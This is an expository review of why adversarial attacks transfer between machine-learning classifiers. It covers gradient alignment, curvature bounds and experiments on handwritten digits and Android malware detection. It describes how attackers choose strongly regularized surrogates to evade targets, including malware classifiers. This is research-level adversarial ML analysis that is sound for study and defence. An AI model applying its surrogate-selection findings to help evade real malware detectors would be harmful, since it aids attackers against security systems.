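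In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common this second kind of attack is. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network, measured how far each successful attack moved the average output of four retrained copies, and classed attacks that barely moved it as bugs. By their loosest cutoff, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. This suggests that very small attacks transfer poorly partly because many of them are bugs, as well as because they stop short of the target's boundary.

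Their measure can't independently confirm that shared features cause transfer, because it classifies an attack as exploiting features based on the attack's effect on other networks. But they found a difference that doesn't depend on other networks. Random cropping, rotation and similar changes restored the correct label for about 86% of attacks built not to transfer, while about 95% of ordinary attacks kept their wrong label.

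The fragile features may also be less real than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted these features from a network trained on labelled images, then tried to learn from them by other methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, ordinary training with labels recovered 64.5% of the accuracy that the original images gave. Contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image without labels, recovered only 7.4%. Robust features worked well with both methods.

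Li and colleagues also found that attacks transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to a training method. This is evidence against the view that fragile features are general properties of the data, but it supports the idea that attacks transfer when classifiers use the same features.

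*Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that attacks crafted on adversarially trained networks transfer better than attacks crafted on ordinary networks. This is harder to fit into the theory, because adversarially trained networks rely less on fragile features. The paper attributes the better transfer to their use of visible features, such as the shapes of objects, which most classifiers also use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled, in which case an attack on one kind could disturb the other. On either account, shared features can explain transfer even if some of them are visible to people.

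Attacks may not transfer reliably between models that use the same features if the models combine them differently. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on artificial data in which each input number was evidence for one class. The networks had fewer internal dimensions than classes, so the classes had to share directions, and evidence for one class affected the scores of others. When the evidence for each class varied independently, every training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between runs. When certain pairs of classes tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, nearly every run produced the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

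## Why attacks transfer: gradient size, gradient alignment and loss variability

Shared features may explain why two classifiers have the same weakness, but they don't explain how much damage a particular attack will do. Demontis and colleagues derived an estimate of that damage from the two classifiers' input gradients. One factor in the estimate depends only on the target, and another depends on how similar the target and surrogate are.

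### Deriving the loss increase

Let L be the target's loss and L̂ the surrogate's. For evasion attacks, Demontis and colleagues define the loss as the negative of the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label, which is +1 or −1. The loss is negative while the classifier is right, and the predicted label changes when the loss passes zero.

If the target's loss is roughly linear near the input, a perturbation δ changes it as follows:

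L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x)

The attacker can't compute ∇L(x), so they choose δ using the surrogate. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation against the surrogate is a step of length ε along its gradient:

δ̂ = ε ∇L̂(x) / ‖∇L̂(x)‖

Substituting this into the first formula gives the increase in the target's loss:

δ̂ · ∇L = ε (∇L̂ · ∇L) / ‖∇L̂‖ = ε · S · R

The two new symbols are the *gradient size*, S, and the *gradient alignment*, R:

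S = ‖∇L‖

R = (∇L̂ · ∇L) / (‖∇L̂‖ ‖∇L‖)

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with perfect knowledge follows the target's gradient, so R is 1 and the loss rises by ε · S. With a surrogate, R is the fraction of that increase the attacker gets. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so in this approximation only its direction matters.

If the surrogate and target swap places, R stays the same but S changes, so transfer can be lopsided.

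### An example with two features

Suppose the target's score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 and the input is (1, 1), whose correct label is +1. The score is 1, so the loss must rise by 1 before the label changes. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, so S is 5 and the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away.

One surrogate has weights (4, 3). Its alignment with the target is

R = (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

The attack needs a budget above 1 / (5 × 0.96), or about 0.208, which is 4% more than it would need with perfect knowledge. With a budget of 0.21, the attacker moves the input to (0.832, 0.874), where the target's score is −0.008.

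A second surrogate has weights (4, −3), so R = (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. An attack that follows this surrogate's gradient moves the input parallel to the target's boundary, so the target's score stays at 1 however large the budget is, and the attack never transfers. If R were negative, the attack would make the target more confident in the correct label.

These results depend on the norm. Under ℓ∞, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. The weights (4, 3) have the same signs as (3, 4), so attacking through the first surrogate works exactly as well as attacking the target directly. Under ℓ1, the whole change goes into the feature with the surrogate's largest weight. For both surrogates, this is the first feature, although changing the second would change the target's score more. The table gives the budget each attack must exceed.

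| Weights the attacker uses | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target's own | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.250 |
| (4, 3) | 0.208 | 0.143 | 0.333 |
| (4, −3) | never works | never works | 0.333 |

The surrogate with weights (4, −3) is useless under ℓ2 but as good as the other surrogate under ℓ1, so a single cosine can't describe a pair of classifiers for every kind of attack. Demontis and colleagues note that the definition of alignment changes slightly for other norms. Under an ℓ∞ budget, S becomes the sum of the absolute gradient entries (here 7), and under an ℓ1 budget, it becomes the largest absolute entry (here 4).

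The derivation also leaves out limits on individual features, like those in the PDF experiment. In the two-feature example, an attacker who could only increase the features could not lower the target's score.

### How much alignment is enough

Let γ be the increase in loss needed to change the label. The attack works, to a first approximation, when ε · S · R is at least γ, which means

R ≥ γ / (εS)

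γ/S approximates the distance D to the target's boundary, so the attack needs an alignment of at least D/ε. This ratio is the α in Tramèr and colleagues' lemma on orthogonal directions.

If the target's boundary is 2 units away and the budget is 5, an R of 0.4 is enough, so the surrogate's gradient can be 66 degrees away from the target's. This alignment is rough but far better than chance. For images with 784 pixels, the cosine between two random directions is typically only about 1/28, or 0.036. An attack with that alignment would need a budget of about 56, and even changing every pixel from black to white moves the image only 28 units.

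The number of dimensions matters more if the attacker alters a network's internal representation instead of its input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* analyses a simple mathematical model in which the probability of strong transfer falls exponentially with the number of internal dimensions. This makes sense if the internal dimensions of separately trained networks are arranged in unrelated ways, because a direction taken from one network is then close to random in another. Each input dimension, however, is the same pixel in both networks. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 networks, attacks on the pixels kept most of their success on other networks, while attacks on internal layers lost much of theirs.

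The threshold applies to each input separately, so an average R isn't enough to predict a transfer rate. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the average R is 0.5. If R is 0.5 for every input, all the attacks transfer. If it is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, only half do.

### Why a larger S doesn't always mean a weaker target

Suppose we double the weights and the constant of the target in the example, so its score becomes 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 12. S doubles from 5 to 10, but every label stays the same. The input's score also doubles, so the boundary is still 2/10 = 0.2 away and the attacker needs the same budget as before. The budget therefore depends on S relative to γ.

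Theoretical work on linear classifiers avoids this problem in different ways. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* scales all weight vectors to length 1, since this leaves the labels unchanged. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) instead compares the score with the length of the weight vector, and shows that small perturbations can fool a linear classifier when the absolute score is much smaller than that length. This condition is easy to meet when there are many features. If each weight has size 0.1, the weight vector has length 1 with 100 features and 2.8 with 784, so an input with the same score is almost three times closer to the boundary with 784 features.

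The scale of S also depends on the loss. Neural networks usually train with cross-entropy, which for two classes is log(1 + exp(L)), where L is the loss defined above. Its gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. In the example, doubling the weights and constant would reduce the size of this gradient from 1.34 to 1.19. Using cross-entropy would not change R, because with two classes the gradients of both losses point in the same direction.

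Demontis and colleagues compare S only between models trained by the same learning algorithm, because different algorithms put scores on different scales. For example, an SVM's loss on a training example is zero once the example's score is at least 1 on the correct side, whereas logistic regression's loss keeps falling slightly as the score grows. A larger S for a linear SVM than for a neural network therefore doesn't show that the SVM is easier to fool.

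Even within one algorithm, S is an imperfect measure. Weaker regularization allows larger weights, which increase S but usually also increase the scores of correctly classified inputs. The target becomes easier to fool only if S grows faster than those scores. Dividing S by γ for each input would account for this, but Demontis and colleagues average S itself over the test inputs.

### Loss variability

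Their third quantity, *loss variability* or V, doesn't appear in the formula ε · S · R. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at an input when the attacker retrains the surrogate on different samples from the same source:

V = E[L̂(x)²] − (E[L̂(x)])²

Here E means the average over training sets. Suppose five surrogates have losses of −1.2, −1.1, −1.0, −0.9 and −0.8 at the same input. Their average is −1 and their variance V is 0.02. With losses of −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, the average would still be −1, but V would be 2. Doubling all the scores multiplies V by four, so V, too, can be compared only within one learning algorithm.

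The argument for V is based on how the attacker searches for a perturbation. A flexible surrogate's loss may have many small peaks, and gradient ascent stops at one of them, often close to the original input. If the peaks come from quirks of the training sample, a classifier trained on other data will have its peaks elsewhere, and the attack can fail even against a target of the same type. A strongly regularized surrogate has a smoother loss with fewer peaks, so the attacker can climb further and is more likely to reach a point where the target's loss is also high.

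This is a plausible argument, but V measures the problem only indirectly. Demontis and colleagues compute it at the original inputs, while the argument concerns the points where attacks end up. V also depends on the loss's value rather than its gradient. If retraining changed only a linear surrogate's constant term, V would be positive even though every version produced the same attack.

Nor can local peaks explain why unstable *linear* surrogates would transfer poorly, since a linear loss has a single best point within the budget. For them, the more likely problem is alignment. Suppose the surrogate's and the target's weights each consist of the same common part, of length 1, plus independent noise of length n at right angles to it and to the other's noise. Then

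R = 1 / (1 + n²)

With n = 1, the gradient alignment R is 0.5. If stronger regularization halves the noise in both models without changing the common part, R rises to 0.8. In linear models, the loss variability V may therefore predict transfer mainly because unstable training, which raises V, also lowers R.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula is exact for linear classifiers under the loss that Demontis and colleagues use. For other models, it works best if the budget is small or the loss curves only slightly, as it does in a strongly regularized model. A more accurate formula includes a second-order term:

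L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇L(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Its largest eigenvalue, σ, measures the sharpest upward curvature in any direction. The extra term is at most ½σε², which grows with the square of the budget ε. With S = 1, R = 1 and σ = 0.5, a budget of 0.2 gives a linear increase of 0.2, and curvature adds at most 0.01. With a budget of 5, the linear increase is 5 and curvature adds at most 6.25.

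Curvature also allows attacks to transfer when R is 0. In the same example, a step of 2 units at right angles to the target's gradient could raise the target's loss by 1 if the loss curves most sharply in that direction. This is one possible reason attacks transferred between large ImageNet classifiers with almost orthogonal gradients.

A small gradient therefore does not guarantee safety. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) approximates the largest change in a model's output as ε · S · (1 + εC), where ε is the attack budget, S is the size of the output's gradient, and C measures curvature relative to S. If C is 0.5 and ε is 2, the largest change is about twice the linear estimate, ε · S.

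*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) derives limits on the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier, and both the upper and the lower limit fall as curvature increases. The lower limit, as restated by Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, is

γ/S − 2σγ²/S³

The first term is the linear distance D. With γ = 1 and S = 5, D is 0.2, and a curvature of 5 reduces the limit to 0.12. This limit is cautious, since solving the quadratic directly gives about 0.18. Both limits apply to an attacker with perfect knowledge, so they describe the target's vulnerability but not how much of it a surrogate would reveal.

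Curvature can also make R misleading. Suppose the surrogate's loss is simply x₁, and the target's has fine ripples:

L(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂)

The ripples change the loss by no more than 0.01, so the two boundaries almost coincide. But at an input with x₂ = 0, the target's gradient is (1, 10) and R is only 0.1. An attack that follows the smooth surrogate still transfers well, because S is about 10 and S · R is 1. γ/S underestimates the distance to the boundary by a factor of about ten, because it extends the steep side of a ripple indefinitely. If the two models swap roles, a one-step attack crafted on the rippled model puts nearly all of its perturbation into x₂ and needs about ten times the budget to fool the smooth one.

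In the linear approximation, an attack crafted on a surrogate cannot do better than one crafted with perfect knowledge of the target, because R is never more than 1. In practice, surrogate attacks sometimes do better. For example, Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a digit classifier on small attacks, and it resisted direct attacks better than attacks crafted on a surrogate. Demontis and colleagues attribute such results to smoother surrogates, which can lead the attacker past the target's poor local maxima.

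The formula doesn't work for trees because their gradient is 0 almost everywhere. It predicts no increase in loss for any budget, although a small change to one feature may be enough to change the label. R is also undefined, because computing it would require dividing by zero.

### Bounds that include smoothness

*TRS* (2021) takes curvature into account and sets limits on the probability of transfer. It counts an attack as transferring if both models label the input correctly beforehand and both get it wrong afterwards. It assumes that

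- the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε;
- both losses are β-smooth, meaning that moving an input by one unit changes the gradient by at most β;
- neither model's gradient is ever longer than B.

The paper's upper limit for attacks that accept any wrong label is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + R_max)/2)) − βε²]

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary inputs, R_max is the highest alignment at any input, and ℓ_min is either model's lowest loss for a wrong label on an ordinary input, whichever is lower. The losses are now cross-entropy-type losses, which are never negative. The budget must be small enough to keep the denominator positive.

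The square root arises because one perturbation can't point fully along two different gradients, and the best single direction is halfway between them. If the gradients are orthogonal, a step at 45 degrees to each keeps 71% of its length along both. The rest of the proof bounds the effect of curvature and then applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average.

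Orthogonal gradients alone give little protection, because the factor 1 + √((1 + R_max)/2) falls only from 2 for perfectly aligned gradients to 1.71 for orthogonal ones. With ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 0.05, ℓ_min = 3, B = 1, β = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 5.7% for aligned gradients and 5.3% for orthogonal ones. Alignment matters more near the largest budget the theorem allows. If ε rises to 1, the limit is 34% for orthogonal gradients, and the theorem gives no limit for aligned ones.

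The theorem will rarely apply in practice. An ℓ_min of 3 means that neither model ever gives a wrong label a probability above 5%. If either model makes one confident mistake on an ordinary input, ℓ_min is close to zero, so the denominator is negative and the theorem gives no limit.

*TRS* also derives a lower limit on transfer, which rises with gradient alignment and falls as the models become less smooth. But this limit is never above zero when the surrogate and target are identical, even though every attack that fools one must then fool the other. The limit may depend on the right factors, but it can't be a good estimate of how much transfer to expect.

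A third result in the paper doesn't use gradients. Suppose two classifiers each have an error rate of at most e, and the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between altered and ordinary inputs. The share of attacks that fool the target is then at most 2e + ρ below the share that fool the surrogate. If the altered inputs keep their true labels, however, the surrogate gets at most e + ρ of them wrong. With e = 2% and ρ = 10%, at most 12% of attacks fool the surrogate, so the lower bound for the target is at most 12% − 14% = −2%. The result therefore doesn't show that accurate classifiers must have similar boundaries, and it guarantees no transfer for genuine evasion attacks, which work because altered inputs are unlike ordinary ones.

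The experiments in *TRS* give better support for combining orthogonality with smoothness. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for orthogonal gradients had 0.0% accuracy under a many-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Adding a penalty on gradient size at the training images raised this to 15.7%, and penalizing the largest gradient near each image raised it to 50.5%. But these attacks targeted the whole ensemble directly, and smaller gradients also make each member harder to fool, so the gain can't all be due to reduced transfer.

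### Smoother surrogates and smoother targets

*TRS* treats smoothness as a defence, but smoothness can also help the attacker. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, used the lower limit to study what makes a good surrogate. They replaced β, which covers the whole input space, with the largest curvature at ordinary inputs, which is easier to estimate. This gives a tighter limit, but an attack moves the input away from ordinary data and into regions where the loss may curve more.

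In their version, a smoother surrogate and better alignment both raise the guaranteed amount of transfer, but the two aims can conflict. Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother, which follows from the second-order formula. At a training example where the loss is at a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ½σε². Training against that perturbation therefore penalizes σ, and the penalty grows with ε². But Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training also reduces the surrogate's alignment with ordinary targets. They suggest that a little adversarial training helps transfer because smoothness improves quickly at first, while a lot hurts it because alignment keeps falling after the surrogate is smooth.

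The theory is less clear about the target. Zimmer and Karame give each model its own limits on curvature and gradient size, and conclude that a *less* smooth target resists transfer better. Their formula doesn't establish this, because more curvature in the target raises the upper limit on transfer. They argue that a less smooth target also has a gradient less like the surrogate's, but this difference has little effect in the formula. In the numerical example above, if the target's curvature rises from 1 to 3 while alignment falls from 1 to 0, the limit on transfer rises from 5.7% to 6.2%. The conclusion may still be right, since a higher limit doesn't mean that more attacks transfer, but it needs experimental support.

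*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) comes closest to turning the argument for V into a theorem. It treats the surrogates as a sample from one population of models and the target as a member of another. Its bound on how well an attack transfers depends on how well the attack works on the surrogates, how sharply their loss changes around the altered input, and how much the two populations differ. If the target's loss is slightly shifted, an attack that ends on a broad plateau is more likely to keep working than one that ends on a narrow peak. Unlike V, the sharpness term measures stability at the altered input the attacker sends. But an attacker with no access to the target can't measure how much the two populations differ, and so can't use the bound to calculate the chance of success.

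## Testing the three quantities on handwritten digits and Android malware

Demontis and colleagues tested gradient size, gradient alignment and loss variability on two tasks, telling handwritten eights from nines and telling malicious Android apps from harmless ones. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularized version of each of six kinds of classifier. They used the random forests only as targets, so there were ten surrogates and twelve targets.

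For the digits, Demontis and colleagues trained each target on 5,900 MNIST images and each surrogate on a different 5,900 with their true labels. The attacker never queried the target. They altered 1,000 test images of both digits within an ℓ2 budget of up to 5 and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. Their transfer rate is the target's error rate on all the altered images, including any that did not fool the surrogate. Ordinary mistakes account for 1 to 3 percentage points of this rate.

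The apps came from the Drebin collection, which has about 120,000 harmless apps and 5,000 malicious ones. Each app becomes a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 features, out of roughly a million, whose frequencies differed most between the two classes. They used 30,000 apps to train each classifier and then attacked 1,000 malicious apps from the rest. As in the PDF experiment, the attacker could only add features, here up to 30 per app. They set each target's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless apps. The evasion rate is the share of the 1,000 malicious apps that the target labelled harmless, including the 5% to 13% that it would have missed without the attack.

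### Regularizing the target

When the attacker knew the target perfectly, small changes to the inputs caused many more errors in the weakly regularized version of each learner. The figures are percentages of altered inputs that the target mislabelled.

| Target | Digits (ε = 1), weak | Digits (ε = 1), strong | Malware (5 added features), weak | Malware (5 added features), strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
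| Linear SVM | 96 | 19 | 98 | 27 |
| Logistic regression | 89 | 60 | 84 | 57 |
| Ridge classifier | 100 | 83 | 99 | 34 |
| RBF SVM | 17 | 10 | 49 | 17 |
| Neural network | 31 | 21 | 57 | 35 |

In every row, the strongly regularized version also had the smaller gradient, as the theory predicts. For the RBF SVM, Demontis and colleagues give an average gradient size of 0.16 with weak regularization and 0.08 with strong regularization. Comparing S between learners would have been misleading, because the weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients of all, but the weakly regularized SVM and ridge classifier were easier to fool.

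Strong regularization offers little protection once the attack budget is large. At ε = 5, all ten targets in the table mislabelled essentially every digit. With 30 added features, 95% of the malware evaded the strongly regularized linear SVM and 97% evaded the strongly regularized network.

Regularizing the target also helped much less when the attacker had only a surrogate. At ε = 1, the best surrogate for the linear SVMs was another linear SVM with strong regularization. Its attacks fooled the weakly regularized target 28% of the time and the strongly regularized one 14% of the time, a gap of 14 points, compared with 77 when the attacker had the target's weights. A likely reason is that much of the weakly regularized SVM's large gradient comes from quirks of its own training images. An attacker who has the target's weights can exploit those quirks, but a surrogate trained on other images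 doesn't reveal them.

On malware, the strongly regularized target was sometimes easier to evade. With 30 added features, attacks crafted on the strongly regularized linear SVM evaded the weakly regularized network 84% of the time and the strongly regularized one 90% of the time. Part of that difference is ordinary error, since the strongly regularized network missed 11% of unaltered malware and the weakly regularized one missed 5%. Still, the perfect-knowledge results are not enough to conclude that a regularized target always resists transferred attacks better.

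### Regularizing the surrogate

The surrogate's regularization made a large difference to how well attacks transferred on the digits. The table shows the target's percentage error for part of the transfer matrix at ε = 2, with surrogates trained on all 5,900 of their images.

| Surrogate | Linear SVM, weak | Linear SVM, strong | Network, weak | Network, strong | Forest, no depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
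| No attack | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear SVM, weak | 27 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 49 |
| Linear SVM, strong | 80 | 70 | 68 | 59 | 56 |
| RBF SVM, weak | 63 | 51 | 56 | 48 | 55 |
| RBF SVM, strong | 76 | 66 | 69 | 60 | 57 |
| Network, weak | 65 | 49 | 60 | 46 | 54 |
| Network, strong | 75 | 63 | 67 | 58 | 56 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100 | 79 | 90 | 73 | – |

Attacks crafted on the strongly regularized SVM fooled the weakly regularized SVM 80% of the time, compared with only 27% for attacks crafted on a second SVM with the same settings as the target. Even against the weakly regularized network, the strongly regularized linear SVM was a better surrogate than another network of the same kind.

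Gradient alignment helps explain this. Two weakly regularized linear SVMs trained on different images had an average R of 0.14, so their gradients were about 82 degrees apart. R was 0.88 for two strongly regularized SVMs and 0.32 for a strongly regularized surrogate and a weakly regularized target.

These numbers fit the simple picture in which each model's weights are a common part plus independent noise. If that is right, the alignment between a noisy model and a cleaner one should be the geometric mean of the alignments within each kind:

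√(0.14 × 0.88) = 0.35

The measured values were 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which SVM was the surrogate. For logistic regression, the same calculation gives 0.36, and the measured values were 0.35 and 0.37. For ridge classifiers, it gives 0.29, and the measured values were 0.27 and 0.28. An attacker can't change the noise in the target but can choose a less noisy surrogate.

The table also shows why R alone doesn't predict the transfer rate. The strongly regularized SVM surrogate was much better aligned with a strongly regularized target (0.88) than with a weakly regularized one (0.32), yet its attacks fooled the weakly regularized target more often. That target's larger gradient made up for the poorer alignment.

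Demontis and colleagues then trained the surrogates on a fifth of the data, or 1,180 images. The next table gives each surrogate's average percentage transfer rate over all twelve targets at ε = 2.

| Surrogate | Weak, 1,180 images | Weak, 5,900 images | Strong, 1,180 images | Strong, 5,900 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41 | 22 | 64 | 69 |
| Logistic regression | 51 | 31 | 57 | 51 |
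| Ridge classifier | 18 | 21 | 39 | 43 |
| RBF SVM | 57 | 57 | 64 | 68 |
| Neural network | 55 | 56 | 58 | 66 |

For every learner, the strongly regularized version transferred better with either amount of data, and most of these versions transferred nearly as well with fewer images. Surprisingly, the weakly regularized linear SVM and logistic regression transferred much worse with more data. This may be because C multiplies the total error on the training set, so the same C means weaker regularization when there are five times as many images.

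The type of learner mattered too. Even the strongly regularized ridge classifier was a worse surrogate than the weakly regularized network.

As expected, surrogates with higher loss variability V tended to transfer less well. Demontis and colleagues also tested whether the advantage of strong regularization was consistent across their ten repetitions. For the digits, the p-values were below 0.01 for all five learners, which in this kind of test means that the strongly regularized surrogate did better in every repetition. On malware with 30 added features, the p-values of 0.02 for logistic regression and the neural network mean that it did better in nine of the ten. Because the repetitions all drew on the same two collections, the test shows that the result is stable within each collection, but not how far it extends to others.

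One drawback of strongly regularized surrogates is that the attacker must change the input more to fool them. For one digit shown in the paper, the smallest successful change was 1.7 for the strongly regularized linear SVM and 0.45 for the weakly regularized one. For the RBF SVMs, it was 1.1 and 0.85, respectively. The strongly regularized linear SVM needs a larger change because its boundary is farther from the image. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to nearby local peaks in a complex model's loss, but linear SVMs have no such peaks. The larger changes don't explain why attacks from strongly regularized surrogates transfer better in the tables, because every surrogate there had the same budget.

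*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that attacks on more complex models are more likely to transfer. It compared networks with linear classifiers, whereas Demontis and colleagues compare two versions of the same learner, so they could both be right. But the digit results raise a doubt about the first paper's conclusion. Attacks crafted on the strongly regularized linear SVM fooled the weakly regularized network 68% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded 49% of the time. Attacks crafted on the weakly regularized SVM fooled the same network only 12% of the time. Whether attacks on a linear classifier transfer to networks may therefore depend heavily on how the classifier was regularized.

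### The same test on malware

Transfer was less consistent on malware than on handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of malware samples that evaded detection with ten added features, using surrogates trained on the full surrogate training set of 30,000 apps.

| Surrogate | Linear SVM, weak | Linear SVM, strong | Ridge, weak | Network, weak | Network, strong | Forest, no depth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
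| No attack | 13 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Linear SVM, weak | 83 | 15 | 15 | 25 | 17 | 5 |
| Linear SVM, strong | 65 | 38 | 11 | 51 | 46 | 7 |
| Ridge, strong | 65 | 15 | 80 | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Network, weak | 85 | 26 | 13 | 60 | 33 | 6 |
| Network, strong | 68 | 33 | 10 | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| Perfect knowledge | 100 | 56 | 100 | 83 | 65 | – |

Averaged over all twelve targets, strong regularization raised the linear SVM's transfer rate from 24% to 34% and the ridge classifier's from 18% to 28%, but left the network's at 35%. Against the weakly regularized SVM, however, both the SVM and the network were better surrogates when they were also weakly regularized. The strongly regularized SVM's alignment with this target was only 0.13, compared with 0.22 between two weakly regularized SVMs. On this task, strong regularization seems to change which features a model relies on, as well as removing noise.

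A target can be easy to evade even when few attacks transfer to it, as the weakly regularized ridge classifier shows. An attacker with perfect knowledge got every malicious app past it by adding ten features. Attacks built on surrogates of other types succeeded at most 19% of the time, because the surrogates' gradients had little in common with the target's (R was at most 0.18). An attacker who guessed that the target was a ridge classifier could have reached 80%.

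Demontis and colleagues also ran poisoning attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the target's training data instead of altering inputs after training. Strongly regularized targets were again less vulnerable, but the best surrogate was usually regularized about as strongly as the target.

### How well alignment predicts transfer

Demontis and colleagues tested R by comparing it with two other measurements for each of the 100 pairings of classifiers that have gradients. The first is the similarity between the attack crafted on the surrogate and the attack crafted on the target. The second is the target's error under the surrogate's attack divided by its error under a perfect-knowledge attack. The table gives the correlations with R. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Kendall's measures only how well their rankings agree.

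| Compared with R | Task and budget | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the perturbations | Digits, ε = 5 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Similarity of the perturbations | Malware, 30 features | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Ratio of errors | Digits, ε = 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Ratio of errors | Malware, 5 features | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because comparing the attacks on two linear classifiers is almost the same as comparing their gradients. An ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier is the gradient scaled to length ε, except where a pixel would go beyond black or white. Six of the ten classifiers are linear, so this directly affects 36 of the 100 pairings. The nonlinear classifiers add some real information, but probably not much where they are nearly linear.

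The ratio of errors is a better test, because it depends on how often the attacks worked. For the linear SVMs it followed R fairly closely at ε = 1:

| Surrogate | Target | R | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Strong | Strong | 0.88 | 0.74 |

On malware, a Pearson correlation of 0.69 means R accounts for a little under half of the variation in the ratio. The p-values for all these correlations were below 10⁻¹⁰, but they overstate the strength of the evidence because the 100 pairings reuse the same ten kinds of classifier.

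Alignment also matters less when the attacker can make larger perturbations. At ε = 5, attacks between two weakly regularized linear SVMs succeeded 83% of the time, even though their alignment R was only 0.14.

An attacker can't compute R because it requires the target's gradient, which they don't have. Demontis and colleagues instead suggest strong regularization as a rule of thumb. An attacker could also train the same surrogate twice on different data and check how closely the two gradients agree. On the digits, this check would have favoured the strongly regularized SVM by 0.88 to 0.14. But it can mislead when comparing different types of surrogate. On malware, two weakly regularized ridge classifiers agreed better than two weakly regularized SVMs did (0.53 against 0.22), even though the ridge classifier was the worse surrogate.

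### Why the forests failed on digits and held up on malware

The random forests mislabelled about 2% of unaltered digits. At ε = 1, both forests mislabelled between 43% and 54% of the images, whichever surrogate the attacker used, while most other targets still resisted transferred attacks.

Demontis and colleagues examined the trees to find the cause. One tree labeled an image "eight" if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "nine" otherwise. The attack changed the label by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028, a difference too small to see. Tree-learning algorithms set thresholds using values in the training data, so if a pixel is nearly always black in one digit and white in the other, the threshold can end up very close to 0 or 1. An ℓ2 attack alters almost every pixel a little. A budget of 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 0.036, so the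 attack is likely to flip at least one test on every path through a tree.

Much of this error may have been possible without a surrogate, as with the single tree that Papernot and colleagues attacked. Black pixels can only get brighter, so any slight brightening of the background would flip tests like this one in the same direction. If the forest then labelled nearly everything as the same digit, its error would be about 50%, close to what Demontis and colleagues measured for every surrogate. They don't report separate errors for eights and nines or include a random-noise control. The forests also inflate the averages for weak surrogates. Without them, the weakly regularized linear SVM's average transfer rate at ε = 2 falls from 22% to about 17%, while the strongly regularized one's rises from 69% to 72%.

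On malware, by contrast, random forests were the hardest classifiers to fool. Adding 30 features raised their miss rate from 5% to no more than 15%. Changing 30 of 5,000 features leaves most of the tests in most of the trees unaffected, so the majority vote rarely changes. The difference between the two tasks therefore comes largely from the kind of perturbation, and neither result justifies calling forests fragile or robust in general.

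### What regularization costs

Demontis and colleagues advise owners of classifiers to prefer simpler, more strongly regularized models, as long as these still classify ordinary data well. On the digits, this sacrificed little accuracy, since every classifier had an error of 1% to 3%. On malware, strong regularization did not increase the linear models' miss rate, but it raised the RBF SVM's from 5% to 8% and the neural network's from 5% to 11%. Under a perfect-knowledge attack with ten added features, it reduced the share of malware that evaded the network from 83% to 65%, but few owners would accept twice as many misses in everyday use for that reduction.

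Most of the comparison uses two settings per learner, which Demontis and colleagues chose to give similar accuracy. Two settings can show whether regularizing the surrogate more helps, but not at what point it stops helping. There must be such a point, because a surrogate regularized heavily enough learns nothing useful. For one network, they also plotted gradient size and error under attack over a range of weight decay values, and both fell as the penalty grew. They give no such curve for surrogates.

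### An SVM with evenly spread weights

The usual SVM penalty limits the sum of the squared weights, which still allows a few of them to be large. An attacker who can change only a few features will change the ones with the largest weights, so defending against this attacker means reducing the largest absolute weight, which is S under an ℓ1 budget.

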